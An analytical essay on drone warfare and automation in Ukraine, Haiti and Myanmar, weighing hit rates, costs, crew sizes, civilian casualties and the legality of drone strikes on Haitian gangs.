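Finding targets is probably the most automated step. Bondar reports that AI replaces 99% of human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text. That figure must be an estimate, but software is well suited to processing hours of intercepted radio.

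The decision to strike has changed least. Bondar told Nover in early 2025 that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). The Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is the best evidence that this has begun to change.

Counting only pilots understates how many people a drone attack requires. The Lyutyi, a long-range Ukrainian drone that reportedly carries out up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route by itself. But one operator told CSIS that before each mission, analysts he has never met send him a 15-to-20-page plan that sets out the flight minute by minute. He then steers most of the final approach by hand, to a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. Automating his steering would not reduce the number of analysts.

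### Why jamming pushes both armies toward autonomy

Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block signals within about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS, so an FPV pilot can lose the radio link just before impact. A drone with automated terminal guidance can lock on to its target from outside that range and finish the flight without a radio link, so jamming the link does not stop it.

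Software also helps pilots with jamming and signal delays. Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones. Operators described signal delays of two to three seconds. In that time, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres, so it is no longer where the pilot sees it on the screen.

The weak point of long-range drones is satellite navigation. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russia has responded by letting Gerans compare the ground below with stored pictures. Some Ukrainian long-range drones use a similar method. It replaces few people, since a basic Geran already has no pilot, but it makes the drone harder to stop.

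Fibre-optic cable is a strong rival to autonomy. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that cable-guided drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Cable solves the jamming problem by keeping a pilot in control to the end, so it saves no labour. But fibre became much more expensive in 2026, while guidance modules are cheap. If that continues, armies will have a financial reason to choose autonomy, which needs less from the pilot.

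### Hit rates with and without automated guidance

The usual way to add guidance to a drone is to attach a module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, according to a speaker at an event that CSIS published as *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*. CSIS reports that this raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures come from interviews in which several people from different military organizations and companies agreed on them. That is better evidence than one company's advertisement, but some of the interviewees sell the modules, and nobody appears to have run a controlled trial with the same crews, weather and targets. If commanders give the scarce guided drones to good crews, or save them for tanks in open fields, part of the improvement comes from those choices and not from the software.

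The study's summary, that strikes become "three to four times more likely to succeed", doesn't quite match its figures. The success rate rises fivefold between the midpoints of the two ranges, from 15% to 75%. A factor of three to four fits only if unguided drones hit close to 20% of the time.

Success also depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Frontline operators said that missions with small, cheap FPVs usually succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. Guidance would roughly double a skilled pilot's success rate and multiply a beginner's by five or more. It also shortens training, because soldiers can learn to use the automated functions in 30 minutes to a day. An army that loses an experienced pilot can therefore recover most of the lost ability by giving a new recruit a guidance module, and an armed group that never had a skilled pilot could gain that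 ability the same way.

A hit also may not destroy the target. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably reach the tank but may miss the weak spot where an expert would aim. The pilot can sometimes adjust the aim if the link to the drone holds.

StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), a weaker source, allows a rough check because it reports that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 targets in June 2026. Ukraine probably makes between 7 and 10 million drones a year, or about 600,000 to 800,000 a month, so it gets roughly one hit for every three or four drones. That is better than the 10–15% for ordinary FPV missions but far below the 70–80% for guided ones. The comparison is inconclusive because it includes both heavy bombers that strike many times and reconnaissance drones that never strike, but it suggests that the army as a whole is nowhere near the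 guided rate.

One maker, The Fourth Law, told CSIS that its module costs around $50 to $100. That price excludes the work of fitting a module to a new model of drone, which takes several weeks to a month for another company's kit.

The number of drones with guidance is much less clear. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it acquired that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have such guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025), but no public count shows whether it achieved this. One manufacturer, NORDA Dynamics, had reportedly delivered over 50,000 modules by early 2026. That is more than five times the 2024 purchase but under 2% of the 3 million FPVs that the army expected in 2025. Unless other makers delivered far more, the share of drones with guidance remained far below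 half.

Breaking Defense expected the plan to increase killing power twelve-fold, which looks too high. If half of the drones hit four times as often and the other half don't improve, the same number of drones scores two and a half times as many hits.

### Three people instead of nine

Automated terminal guidance makes each sortie more likely to succeed, but a pilot still has to fly each drone to the target area. Swarm software is meant to remove that need. The best account of its use in combat is a September 2025 Wall Street Journal article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished as *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*. It describes software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, which crews first used to lay mines about a year earlier and later used against Russian soldiers, equipment and buildings.

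In a typical mission, one reconnaissance drone and two bombers attack a trench. The bombers are large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along it, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). The operator gives the drones an area to search and an order to attack when they find an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps the route, and the software determines which bomber drops first and when.

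A Ukrainian officer who uses the system said that such a mission, with three drones, takes three people (a planner, a drone operator and a navigator) instead of nine. His unit had used the software more than a hundred times. Other units had flown as many as eight drones together, but he gave no crew size for those missions, so it is unclear whether three people can handle eight drones.

The officer uses the software, which makes his account more valuable than the company's, though he is anonymous and his comparison is an estimate. He also said that the drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network, and that the software makes each drone more expensive. Neither he nor the company disclosed by how much.

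Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, made larger claims: "You set the target and the drones do the rest." The company had tested 25 drones together and was preparing a test with more than 100. It also said that a human ultimately decides whether to fire. That is hard to reconcile with the officer's description, in which the order to attack comes before the drones have found anything. If no one confirms the target afterwards, a human chooses only the area to attack, and the software chooses what to bomb there.

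Swarmer's software does not seem to have spread quickly. Swarmer (2026) reported revenue of $20,325 for the first quarter of the year, down from $110,704 a year earlier, and expected no further revenue from what had been its largest customer in Ukraine. Units may still be flying with software they already have. But if the army were using it to replace two-thirds of its drone crews, the company would surely earn more than this.

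Ukraine's drones do coordinate, but in small groups, according to Artem Veselov in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (August 2026). He argues that neither side has true swarms on a large scale. Hundreds of Shaheds following preset routes are a large salvo, he says, because they don't reassign targets when some are shot down. Robert Tollast of RUSI likewise told the Journal that Swarmer's missions fall short of a full swarm, though he found even limited coordination impressive.

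Janes, citing the software company Auterion, reported that in January 2026 one operator in Florida commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets. This was a test on a firing range, without Russian jamming. Auterion's joint venture planned to deliver drones to Ukraine within months of its April announcement.

An army can also achieve a great deal without a swarm. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with 117 FPV drones that its agents had positioned nearby. The operation took 18 months to prepare, and Veselov credits its success to planning, deception and logistics, all of which were done by people.

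### What a hit costs

These figures can replace some of the invented numbers in the cost formula, (*d* + *k*) ÷ *p*. A simple Ukrainian FPV costs about $400 without its warhead, and a module adds about $75, the middle of the maker's range. The Swarmer officer's figures imply three people per drone without swarm software and one with it. The crew cost of $50 per person per sortie is still an assumption. In the last column, a "crew turn" is one person taking part in one sortie.

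| Case | Drone and module (*d*) | Crew (*k*) | Hit rate (*p*) | Cost per hit | Crew turns per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no guidance | $400 | $150 | 15% | $3,667 | 20 |
| Highly skilled pilot, no guidance | $400 | $150 | 40% | $1,375 | 7.5 |
| Guidance that only doubles an ordinary pilot's rate | $475 | $150 | 30% | $2,083 | 10 |
| Guidance at the rate CSIS reports | $475 | $150 | 75% | $833 | 4 |
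| The same, with one person per drone | $475 | $50 | 75% | $700 | 1.3 |

The module adds $75 to a sortie that already costs $550, so it pays for itself if it raises an ordinary pilot's hit rate from 15% to just over 17%. Guidance would probably still be worth buying even if the people who spoke to CSIS greatly exaggerated its effect. The hit rates also fit their separate statement that crews need one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. At a 75% hit rate, crews need an average of 1.3 drones per target, while eight or nine drones per target corresponds to a hit rate of 11 to 13%.

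Most of the saving in people comes from accuracy. Better guidance cuts the crew turns per hit from 20 to four, and the smaller crew cuts them from four to 1.3. Together they reduce the labour by more than 90%. The guidance device leaves the choice of target to a person and doesn't count as an autonomous weapon. A ruler who wanted to depend on fewer soldiers could achieve most of this reduction with technology already on sale for less than $100.

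The last row is the most speculative because it combines two kinds of software that crews may not have used together. Swarmer's missions also used reusable bombers, not FPVs. The row leaves out the price of the swarm software, which is unknown. On these assumptions, the smaller crew saves $133 per hit, so a modest licence fee could cancel that saving. If each person cost $150 per sortie, the saving would be $400 per hit. An army desperately short of soldiers might pay much more than either amount.

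None of the rows includes the people who find targets, repair drones or bring up supplies. As the crews shrink, those people make up a larger share of the total.

### Ground robots and cargo drones

In 2026, unmanned machines have spread fastest in supplying the front. Ground robots carried out 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October, according to Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026). That is about 1,000 a day and more than four times the January total of 7,511 given in Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

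These robots take soldiers off roads that Russian drones watch constantly, but they don't necessarily reduce the number of soldiers at work, since someone usually drives each robot by remote control. Self-driving is still new. At the end of October 2026, a National Guard regiment carried out its first autonomous supply mission, in which a ground robot travelled 19 kilometres, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026).

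Aerial cargo drones are further along. One operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes for the whole group, and the drones take off one after another and fly there without satellite navigation. The operator takes manual control of each drone only in the last minutes, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). The Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry credits the software, but it wants to expand the programme and doesn't report whether the battalion also received more drones or people.

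Armed ground robots are rarer. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPVs and no infantry. CSIS notes that people controlled all the machines remotely, so the attack may have needed as many operators as a conventional assault needs soldiers. In November 2026 Russian sources reported a Ukrainian attack near Lyman with 28 armed robots, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes how machines increasingly hold parts of the front line, but these robots still depend on people further back.

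### Where automated recognition fails

Software recognizes a target by comparing camera images with patterns it learned from earlier images. Inflatable tanks and camouflage can fool it. Fog, rain, snow and darkness hide the details it needs, and towns are full of shapes that confuse even good sensors and trained operators, according to CSIS. Makers keep retraining the software on new images while the enemy keeps changing its decoys. Fully automatic attack is even riskier, because engineers often can't explain why such a system chose one object over another.

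Telling civilians from fighters is harder than telling a tank from a truck, because the difference is often invisible. The Ukrainian targeting system ZIR can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. But soldiers at the front also drive civilian cars, and a family may flee in one along the same road, so the label "civilian car" doesn't show who is inside. People on foot can also be hard to classify, such as a farmer carrying a long tool or a fighter without a uniform.

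A soldier can also stop being a lawful target within seconds, by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. One Russian prisoner said he saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. A pilot watching the video can see raised hands and call off the attack, but software that can only classify a target as "infantry" would continue it.

The published hit rates measure how often drones reach the target someone marked, so a drone that accurately hits the wrong car counts as a success. Neither army appears to have published how often its software mistakes civilians for soldiers. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because they can rarely tell from a wrecked drone whether a person or a program made the mistake. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was an exception because its code was apparently still readable.

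Even when targeting software has a low error rate, most of the people it flags in a town can be civilians. Suppose, using invented figures, that it correctly flags 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of civilians. At the front, among 1,000 soldiers and 20 civilians, it would flag about 950 soldiers and one civilian. In a town with 100 fighters and 10,000 civilians, it would flag about 95 fighters and 500 civilians, so more than four-fifths of its targets would be civilians. Success on a battlefield that most civilians have left is therefore poor evidence of how the software would perform where rebels live among the population.

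A government that wants to spare civilians would therefore have to keep people watching the screens, so autonomy would save it much less labour. But a ruler willing to treat everyone on a street as an enemy doesn't need software that can tell civilians from fighters.

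## Haiti: a government and a private company use drones against armed gangs

Since March 2025, Haiti's government has used explosive drones against gangs in crowded districts of the capital, Port-au-Prince. It has few police and almost no army, so it hired an American-run company to help. The drones are first-person-view (FPV) models similar to those used in Ukraine, according to Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026). The campaign is a test of what a few hundred people with cheap, human-guided drones can do to armed groups that live among civilians.

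### The Task Force and its contractor

Assassins killed Haiti's last president in 2021. In 2024 the gangs united, took over prisons, burned down police stations and attacked hospitals, according to The Irish Times' *A desperate Haiti turns to Erik Prince* (2025). They came to control an estimated 90% of Port-au-Prince. The state had about 10,000 active police officers, or one for every 1,200 people, and an army of at most 1,000 to fight them. Those figures come from a Haitian Times article reposted by Carroll (2026) in *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti*.

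In late February 2025 Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé set up a special unit called the Task Force. Two days later, on 1 March, it raided the stronghold of Jimmy Chérizier, the gang leader nicknamed "Barbecue", apparently with explosive drones. The raid killed several gang members, and Fils-Aimé praised it, according to JURIST's *Haiti police launch raid on Port-au-Prince gang stronghold* (2025).

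The company behind the drones is Vectus Global, a private military company run by Erik Prince, the founder of Blackwater. A year before the raid, Prince wrote on X that "100 capable police advisers" working with what was left of the police would roll back the gangs, according to Small Wars Journal. Coto (2025) reported in August that Vectus would soon deploy nearly 200 people from various countries under a one-year deal. About 200 contractors were still in Haiti in November 2026, so the two sides must have extended the deal or signed a new one.

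The US ambassador confirmed that the contract covers quadcopter drones and "experienced fighters", according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*. The State Department also gave Vectus a licence to export defence services to Haiti. American companies need such a licence before they can give a foreign force this kind of help. It does not make any particular strike lawful, but Washington could presumably stop much of the company's work by withdrawing it.

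The Task Force operates outside the normal oversight of the National Police, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. Accounts differ on who is in charge. The UN describes a Haitian unit supported by Vectus, while Latin Times, citing the Miami Herald, reports that the company supervises the unit. Foreign contractors also do more than advise, according to *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs* (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026), in which CNN's reporters saw them attack gang positions from helicopters near the hill town of Kenscoff.

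They put the total at more than 2,000 drone strikes by October 2026, or about 100 a month. An average Ukrainian FPV company makes 2,000 drones in about six weeks. Even at $5,000 each, the price the Pentagon planned to pay in its first contest, 2,000 drones would cost $10 million, less than 0.4% of Haiti's annual budget. The contractors' pay and the helicopters probably cost far more, but the government has not disclosed most details of the deal.

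### How many people the drones killed

The most widely quoted count comes from Human Rights Watch, which reviewed data from several sources. It found that drone strikes killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738 in 141 operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61*. IntelliNews reports that attacks rose from 29 between August and October to 57 between November and late January.

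The count gives an average of almost nine deaths per operation, but one operation can use several drones. The security forces used two in the best-known case, in the Simon Pelé neighbourhood, according to *Kamikaze Drone Operations* (2025), an inquiry by the Haitian human rights group RNDDH. Il Post treats the average as nine deaths per drone and contrasts it with Ukraine, where an FPV drone usually kills one person.

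If the 2,000 strikes that CNN reported came at a steady pace and each used one drone, about 1,100 would have happened by 21 January. That would mean around eight drones per operation and slightly more than one death per drone, much as in Ukraine. The pace was not steady, so the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, but nine deaths per drone is very unlikely.

Human Rights Watch counted 17 children among the dead, and 43 adults who were reportedly not members of criminal groups. Together they make up about 5% of the deaths. The other 1,183 people count as gang members mainly because nobody reported otherwise, and no court had examined the evidence against them before they died.

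Human Rights Watch and the UN human rights office, whose count runs to 15 January, both reported 60 bystanders killed and 49 injured. They probably share much of their data, so the matching totals are only weak confirmation. The UN office counted 13 children killed, while Human Rights Watch counted 17.

The 5% figure may be too low. The UN office found that bystanders made up 16% of the people killed or injured in all security operations. Drones may be more precise than police with rifles, because the pilot can watch a target before striking. But investigators may also be quicker to assume that a man killed by a drone in gang territory belonged to the gang.

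The figures for injured bystanders may reflect that bias. They include 30 women and only nine men, which is odd if drones injure passers-by at random. Some injured men may have been recorded as gang members, or avoided hospitals for fear of arrest. Among the dead, though, men outnumber women by 28 to 19, so the pattern is not consistent.

The most closely studied attack took place on 20 September 2025, when the two drones struck Simon Pelé during a birthday party for a gang leader, Steevenson Albert, known as "Djouma". Human Rights Watch (2026) located the site on satellite images, and RNDDH interviewed survivors and relatives, but estimates of the number of children killed still range from three to eight. Since the count is uncertain even for this attack, the totals for 141 operations must be rough too.

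### The UN's figures for 2026

BINUH, the UN's political office in Haiti, publishes quarterly casualty figures that cover gang attacks, vigilante killings and every kind of security operation, not just drone strikes. The figures for the second and third quarters come from UN News' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026) and *Haiti* (2026).

| 2026 | Killed | Injured | Share of casualties from security operations | Bystanders' share of those | Bystanders killed or injured by drones |
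|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 1,642 | 745 | 69% | 24% | 69, including 5 children |
| April–June | 1,408 | 656 | About 40% | About 12% | 9, including 6 children |
| July–September | 1,167 | 459 | About half | 16% | 14, including at least 2 children |

The 69 bystanders were harmed in all the quarter's drone strikes combined, although Small Wars Journal's commentary attributes them to a single strike on a gang leader's home. That is 23 a month in early 2026, compared with about ten a month in the previous ten and a half months, when drone and helicopter operations killed or injured 109 bystanders. The number of attacks roughly doubled over the winter, and the harm to bystanders seems to have risen with it.

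The total number of casualties fell by about a third between the first quarter and the third, mainly because the security forces killed and injured fewer people. Security operations accounted for about 1,650 casualties in the first quarter and around 800 in the third. Gangs accounted for about 640 in the first quarter, more than 1,000 in the second and at least 730 in the third, so the overall fall is not evidence that the campaign weakened them.

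Security operations killed 3,497 people between March 2025 and mid-January 2026, according to UN figures in CounterVortex's *New international 'Gang Suppression Force' for Haiti*. The 1,243 drone deaths, counted over almost the same period, are about 36% of that total. Police on the ground and contractors in helicopters must have killed most of the rest.

### Shelters, human shields and a slow retreat

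After a year of drone strikes, the security forces had not killed or captured any major gang leader. But the strikes forced leaders to move constantly and made it harder for them to attack in daylight, according to *Brokers and patrons*, a March 2026 report by GI-TOC, a research group on organized crime. Leaders also fortified buildings, dug underground shelters and surrounded themselves with civilians to deter strikes.

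Prince told CNN that killing leaders was never the goal and that "wars are won by taking significant numbers of enemy manpower off the battlefield". That strategy works only if gangs lose people faster than they can replace them. Forced recruitment of children tripled over the past year, and UNICEF estimates that between 30% and 50% of gang members are minors. A police commander told CNN that gangs under attack leave their youngest members behind with orders to fight to the end. The number of gang members killed is therefore a poor measure of success, because many of the dead may be the members who were easiest to replace.

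The first visible sign of a shift came in January 2026, when police units and the Task Force broke through barricades to a house linked to Chérizier. They spent about two hours inside and on the property next door, then destroyed the house, according to the Miami Herald's account in the Star-Telegram. A source close to the operation told the newspaper that the unit could now go "where it wants, when it wants". But they did not capture Chérizier, and the unit left the same day.

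By summer, police had pushed gangs out of parts of central Port-au-Prince and secured universities and government buildings. The United Nations (2026) called these gains "partial and fragile" in a July report to the Security Council. In the farming region of Artibonite, where Vectus also supported air operations, security forces inflicted losses on the gangs but did not greatly reduce their ability to attack.

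Some of the violence moved as operations elsewhere in the capital pushed gang members into the Plaine du Cul-de-Sac, where rival gangs were already fighting over territory and illicit income. The area has businesses that gangs can extort and two roads that link the port and an oil terminal with the north, according to BINUH's *Intensification of Gang Violence in the Plaine du Cul-de-Sac Area* (2026). The fighting there killed 463 people between April and June.

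Gangs also massacred at least 105 people in two attacks on Kenscoff in July and August. CNN's reporters thought one of the attacks was meant to gain leverage over the Task Force.

By November the gangs had abandoned some of the central districts that drones had struck most often, Il Post reports. In *Les gangs vont-ils perdre des territoires conquis ?* (2026), the newspaper Le Nouvelliste judged that the gangs' control seemed to be weakening. Security forces had also retaken a power plant and a coast guard base, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute. Gangs still controlled three of Haiti's ten provinces.

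### What the drones contributed

There is good evidence that the drones put the gangs under pressure. The UN concluded in September that security operations had helped to halt the gangs' expansion in Port-au-Prince. A cleric who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones had enabled police to capture a strategic checkpoint on a mountain near Kenscoff. Prince says that gangs used to destroy a police truck every week and that air support has stopped this. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but only one officer died in security operations in the first quarter of 2026.

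The timing makes it hard to credit drones with the gangs' retreat from the city centre. More than 2,000 Salvadoran troops joined the fight in the autumn, according to *Amid War Strains, Washington And Moscow Experiment With A New Tactic* (Ruehl, 2026). They arrived at the end of October with their own explosive drones. An Il Post reporter who was in the city in late November found that gangs had held some streets near the contractors' hotel until a month earlier, around when the troops arrived. The government had also added more than 3,200 police recruits in a year, and the UN-backed Gang Suppression Force, which uses drones only for reconnaissance, had begun patrols in June.

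Drones had therefore been striking the capital for about 20 months before gangs left some of these streets, and the gangs left at about the time thousands of soldiers arrived. The most likely explanation is that drones weakened the gangs and made it safer for ground forces to advance, but that ground forces were still needed to take the streets. A gang withdrawal before October from districts where police had not advanced would be much better evidence that drones alone can drive gangs out.

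Holding territory has been even harder. Police drove gangs out of Bel Air and La Saline in early 2026. GI-TOC reports that operations in Bel Air had killed at least 50 civilians and displaced 5,800 people by March. Gang members gradually returned to both neighbourhoods between July and September. In November, Il Post photographed gang barricades in Bel Air meant to keep the police out.

The cleric who spoke to Il Post doubted that the police and soldiers had enough people to stay in the districts they had just taken. Drones can hit people behind barricades, but holding a district also requires people to check papers and guard streets overnight so that shops can open. Recruitment may help, although the state has cut police training from seven months to less than four. Coordination is also poor. According to Montero's *Haití carece de un plan estratégico para enfrentar a las bandas armadas*,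 the International Crisis Group reported that there was no strategic plan and that foreign interests were setting the priorities.

When the deal became public in early 2025, Prince said he aimed to make it possible within a year to drive from the northern port of Cap-Haïtien to the capital, Port-au-Prince. Eighteen months later, gang checkpoints still blocked the route, international flights to the capital had stopped, and the government had postponed December's elections indefinitely.

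### Whether the strikes are lawful

The legal dispute is largely about whether Haiti is policing criminals or fighting a war. Police may normally kill only when nothing less will stop an imminent threat to life. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters who threaten nobody at that moment, though they must take care to spare civilians.

The UN human rights office applies the policing standard and warned that the armed drone strikes and helicopter gunfire "could be characterized as targeted killings", which would breach human rights law. Human Rights Watch says the strikes appear unlawful and considers at least some of them deliberate extrajudicial killings. Amnesty International's *Haiti* calls on the authorities to explain who operates the drones and under what legal framework.

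Fils-Aimé refuses to negotiate with the gangs and argues that Haiti cannot hold credible elections until it is safer. That is a serious argument for using force, since gangs have taken over whole districts and outgunned the police, but it doesn't justify killing a suspect who is not attacking anyone. Prince justifies such killings only by treating the campaign as a war. If ordinary policing rules apply, a plan to kill large numbers of gang members because they are gang members is close to an admission of unlawful killing.

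The gangs may be organized enough, and the fighting intense enough, for the law of armed conflict to apply. That might help the government justify some strikes, but a lookout or an extortionist would not automatically count as a fighter. An attack on a party with children nearby would still be unlawful if the expected harm to them was excessive compared with the military gain.

The Haitian state remains responsible for the strikes even if it hires a company. The contractors can also be prosecuted as individuals, in Haiti or perhaps in their home countries. Neither the state nor the contractors seem likely to be held to account soon. By August, the UN had received no information that Haiti had opened any investigation into casualties from security operations, including those involving the company. Even ordinary police cases move slowly. In 2025 the UN referred 125 cases of alleged summary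 executions by police to the force's inspectorate, which had completed investigations in only 22 by July 2026.

Blackwater's history suggests that it can be hard to make the punishment of contractors last. Its contractors killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square in 2007. American courts convicted four of them, and President Trump later pardoned all four. The prosecution took years, even though the US government was Blackwater's client and could arrest the men. A Haitian family seeking a prosecution would first have to find out whether a police officer or a contractor flew the drone.

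### Hated gangs and popular uprisings

Haiti's gangs resemble an armed resistance in that they have rifles, know the streets, live among civilians and survived a drone campaign for more than 20 months. But many of the people around them would be glad to see them gone. BINUH documented at least 796 victims of gang rape and other gang-related rape between April and June 2026. Gangs also kidnap residents for ransom and kill people who refuse to pay them. In the period covered by the UN's July report, mobs and self-defence groups killed at least 87 people, many on suspicion of belonging to gangs or helping them.

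A government fighting such gangs should find it fairly easy to get information, at least where residents dare to speak. A movement with broad support would be better hidden, because neighbours would warn it about the police rather than inform on it. In this respect, drones probably look more effective in Haiti than they would be against a popular uprising.

The gangs also benefit from methods that would soon lose a popular movement its support. They pay for weapons through extortion, and they can force children to fight and residents to stay near likely targets. GI-TOC stresses that gang leaders also act as intermediaries between politicians, businesses and the neighbourhoods they control. Some may have survived because powerful people find them useful, rather than because drones are easy to avoid.

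In Madison's terms, drones in Haiti greatly reduced the number of people needed to attack, but not the number needed to govern. Of the results from Haiti, this one carries over best to other countries. About 200 contractors and an undisclosed number of police were enough to kill more than a thousand people in under 11 months. Many of the contractors are foreigners, who are less likely than local police to have relatives in the areas being attacked. A ruler who doubted the army's loyalty could hire such a force. But the force in Haiti could not occupy the capital, and the government still had to bring in thousands of police recruits and foreign soldiers.

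Prince's company also faced unusually weak opposition in the air. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that the gangs made significant use of drones, though some may have tried to get them. Haitian prosecutors have investigated 36 people over an alleged purchase of drones in the Dominican Republic for the gangs, and have released 23 of those people. Contractors face more danger elsewhere. Prince's forces suffered a major battlefield loss in eastern Congo, according to *Erik Prince's forces suffer battlefield loss in Congo* (Donati, 2026).

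In Haiti, the contractors could operate from a hotel in the city centre, a few streets from gang territory, without much fear of air attack. Such a base would be far more dangerous for them if they faced rebels who could build and fly their own drones, as those in Myanmar do.

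## Myanmar: an armed uprising and a state that both have drones

Myanmar's civil war is the closest test so far of whether an armed population can resist a state when both have drones. The rebels were the first to use them in large numbers. The army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi on 1 February 2021 and killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed. Nearly six years later, the resistance still holds more than a third of the country, but the general who led the coup is now president.

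The army started with about 350,000 personnel, jets, artillery and the state's oil and gas income, according to *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026). After the coup, civilians formed armed groups called People's Defence Forces (PDFs), many linked to the National Unity Government, a rival to the army's government. They fought alongside ethnic armies that had sought self-rule in the border regions for decades and already had officers, territory and, in many cases, weapons factories. Unlike Haiti's gangs, the resistance has broad public support.

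### Farm drones as an air force

The first People's Defence Forces (PDFs) fought with slingshots and flintlock rifles like those their ancestors had used against the British, according to *2 years after coup, drones turning the tide for Myanmar’s armed resistance*. Drones were easier to get than rifles. Fighters ordered Chinese camera drones and crop-spraying drones online and brought them in from Thailand or China.

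The first reported resistance drone strike took place in December 2021 in Pale, a township in the central Sagaing region, according to *The war from the sky* (2025) by ACLED, a research group that records conflicts worldwide. Specialized drone units soon formed. Federal Wings and Cloud Wings work with the Karen National Union, an ethnic movement on the Thai border, while Shar Htoo Waw trains other drone crews and supplies them with materials. Fighters posted videos of their strikes, which brought in recruits and donations, some from Myanmar's diaspora.

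Drones let these groups attack outposts they could not have approached on foot, but Arnold thinks homemade bombs on the ground caused most of the army's casualties in this period. The drones' main effect may have been on morale, since soldiers who had never faced an air attack now had to watch the sky. When they ran out of ammunition, some crews flew unarmed drones over bunkers to keep up the pressure on soldiers.

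By 2023 the army had pulled back from much of the countryside into towns and along highways. The PDFs could not follow it there because they were short of ammunition and heavy weapons, and because the National Unity Government had not managed to merge hundreds of local units into larger formations.

### The October 2023 offensive

On 27 October 2023 three ethnic armies launched an offensive called Operation 1027. They were the Arakan Army, from Rakhine State in the west, and the Ta'ang National Liberation Army (TNLA) and the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA), both from Shan State in the north-east, near China. They had spent months buying drones in bulk from Chinese shops, and People's Defence Force (PDF) drone crews with two years' experience joined them.

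Rebels probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs from drones during the operation, according to Arnold. One soldier who retreated told ACLED that the bombs came down "one batch after another like rain". The drones hit hilltop bases that the army had fortified over decades, and rebel infantry then overran them. In Kayah State, rebels took the town of Shadaw without a firefight or any casualties of their own.

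Other groups attacked while the army was in disarray. By the end of 2024 the resistance had seized over 40% of the country, the army had stable control of only 21%, and the rest was contested, according to BBC estimates that Arnold cites.

Drones were only part of the reason the offensive succeeded. Three years of war had worn the army down, and the three ethnic armies coordinated well and used captured artillery and mortars in their next attacks. Arnold calls drones "essential" to the offensive but adds that they did not replace other weapons. That seems right, because PDFs had been flying drones since 2021 without taking many towns. In 2023, organized armies with money bought far more drones and had the infantry to follow up.

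Attacks deep in army territory achieved less. In November 2024, after nearly a year of planning, rebels sent 24 drones against an air base and a division's headquarters at Meiktila. They damaged two aircraft and two weapons factories. Such raids were too rare to keep the army's jets on the ground.

### The army catches up

The army had owned drones for years, mainly a few large Chinese ones for surveillance, and was slow to recognize the value of cheap ones. It later started buying them, but four rebel fighters told Reuters in 2024 that they had seen only a handful at the front at any one time.

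In mid-2024 the army copied its enemies by buying 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones from China and refitting them. That July it set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare under a general to train crews across the country. China supplied drones, training and help with production, while Russia sent surveillance drones and jammers and probably shared lessons from its war in Ukraine. By late 2025 the army had 19 drone models, according to ACLED data in The Star's *Junta regains ground with drones, 'human waves'* (2025).

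The low price of farm drones let the rebels build an air force, but it also let the army match them at little cost. At the $3,000 to $6,250 that rebels paid for each drone, the army's first big order would have cost between $6 million and $19 million. That is less than 5% of the more than $400 million worth of arms that Russia alone transferred to Myanmar in the first two years after the coup.

Jamming probably hurt the rebels more than the army's own drones did. By mid-2025, upgraded jammers with a range of up to 1,000 metres protected almost all the army's major bases, according to ACLED. A small group in Sagaing gave up on drones after losing seven to jammers. Richer groups such as the Kachin Independence Army, which fights in the far north, could still find ways around the jamming.

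Replacements were also harder to get. The army asked China to stop drones and parts from reaching the rebels, and China tightened its border controls in November 2024. The price of a farm drone rose from $3,000 in 2023 to $6,250 in 2025, partly because Myanmar's currency had lost value.

For a reusable drone, losses matter even more than price. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $3,000 drone survives 50 flights before jamming and a $6,250 one survives only 10 afterwards. The cost of the drone per flight rises more than tenfold:

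**$3,000 ÷ 50 = $60, but $6,250 ÷ 10 = $625**

The higher price alone would have raised it only to $125.

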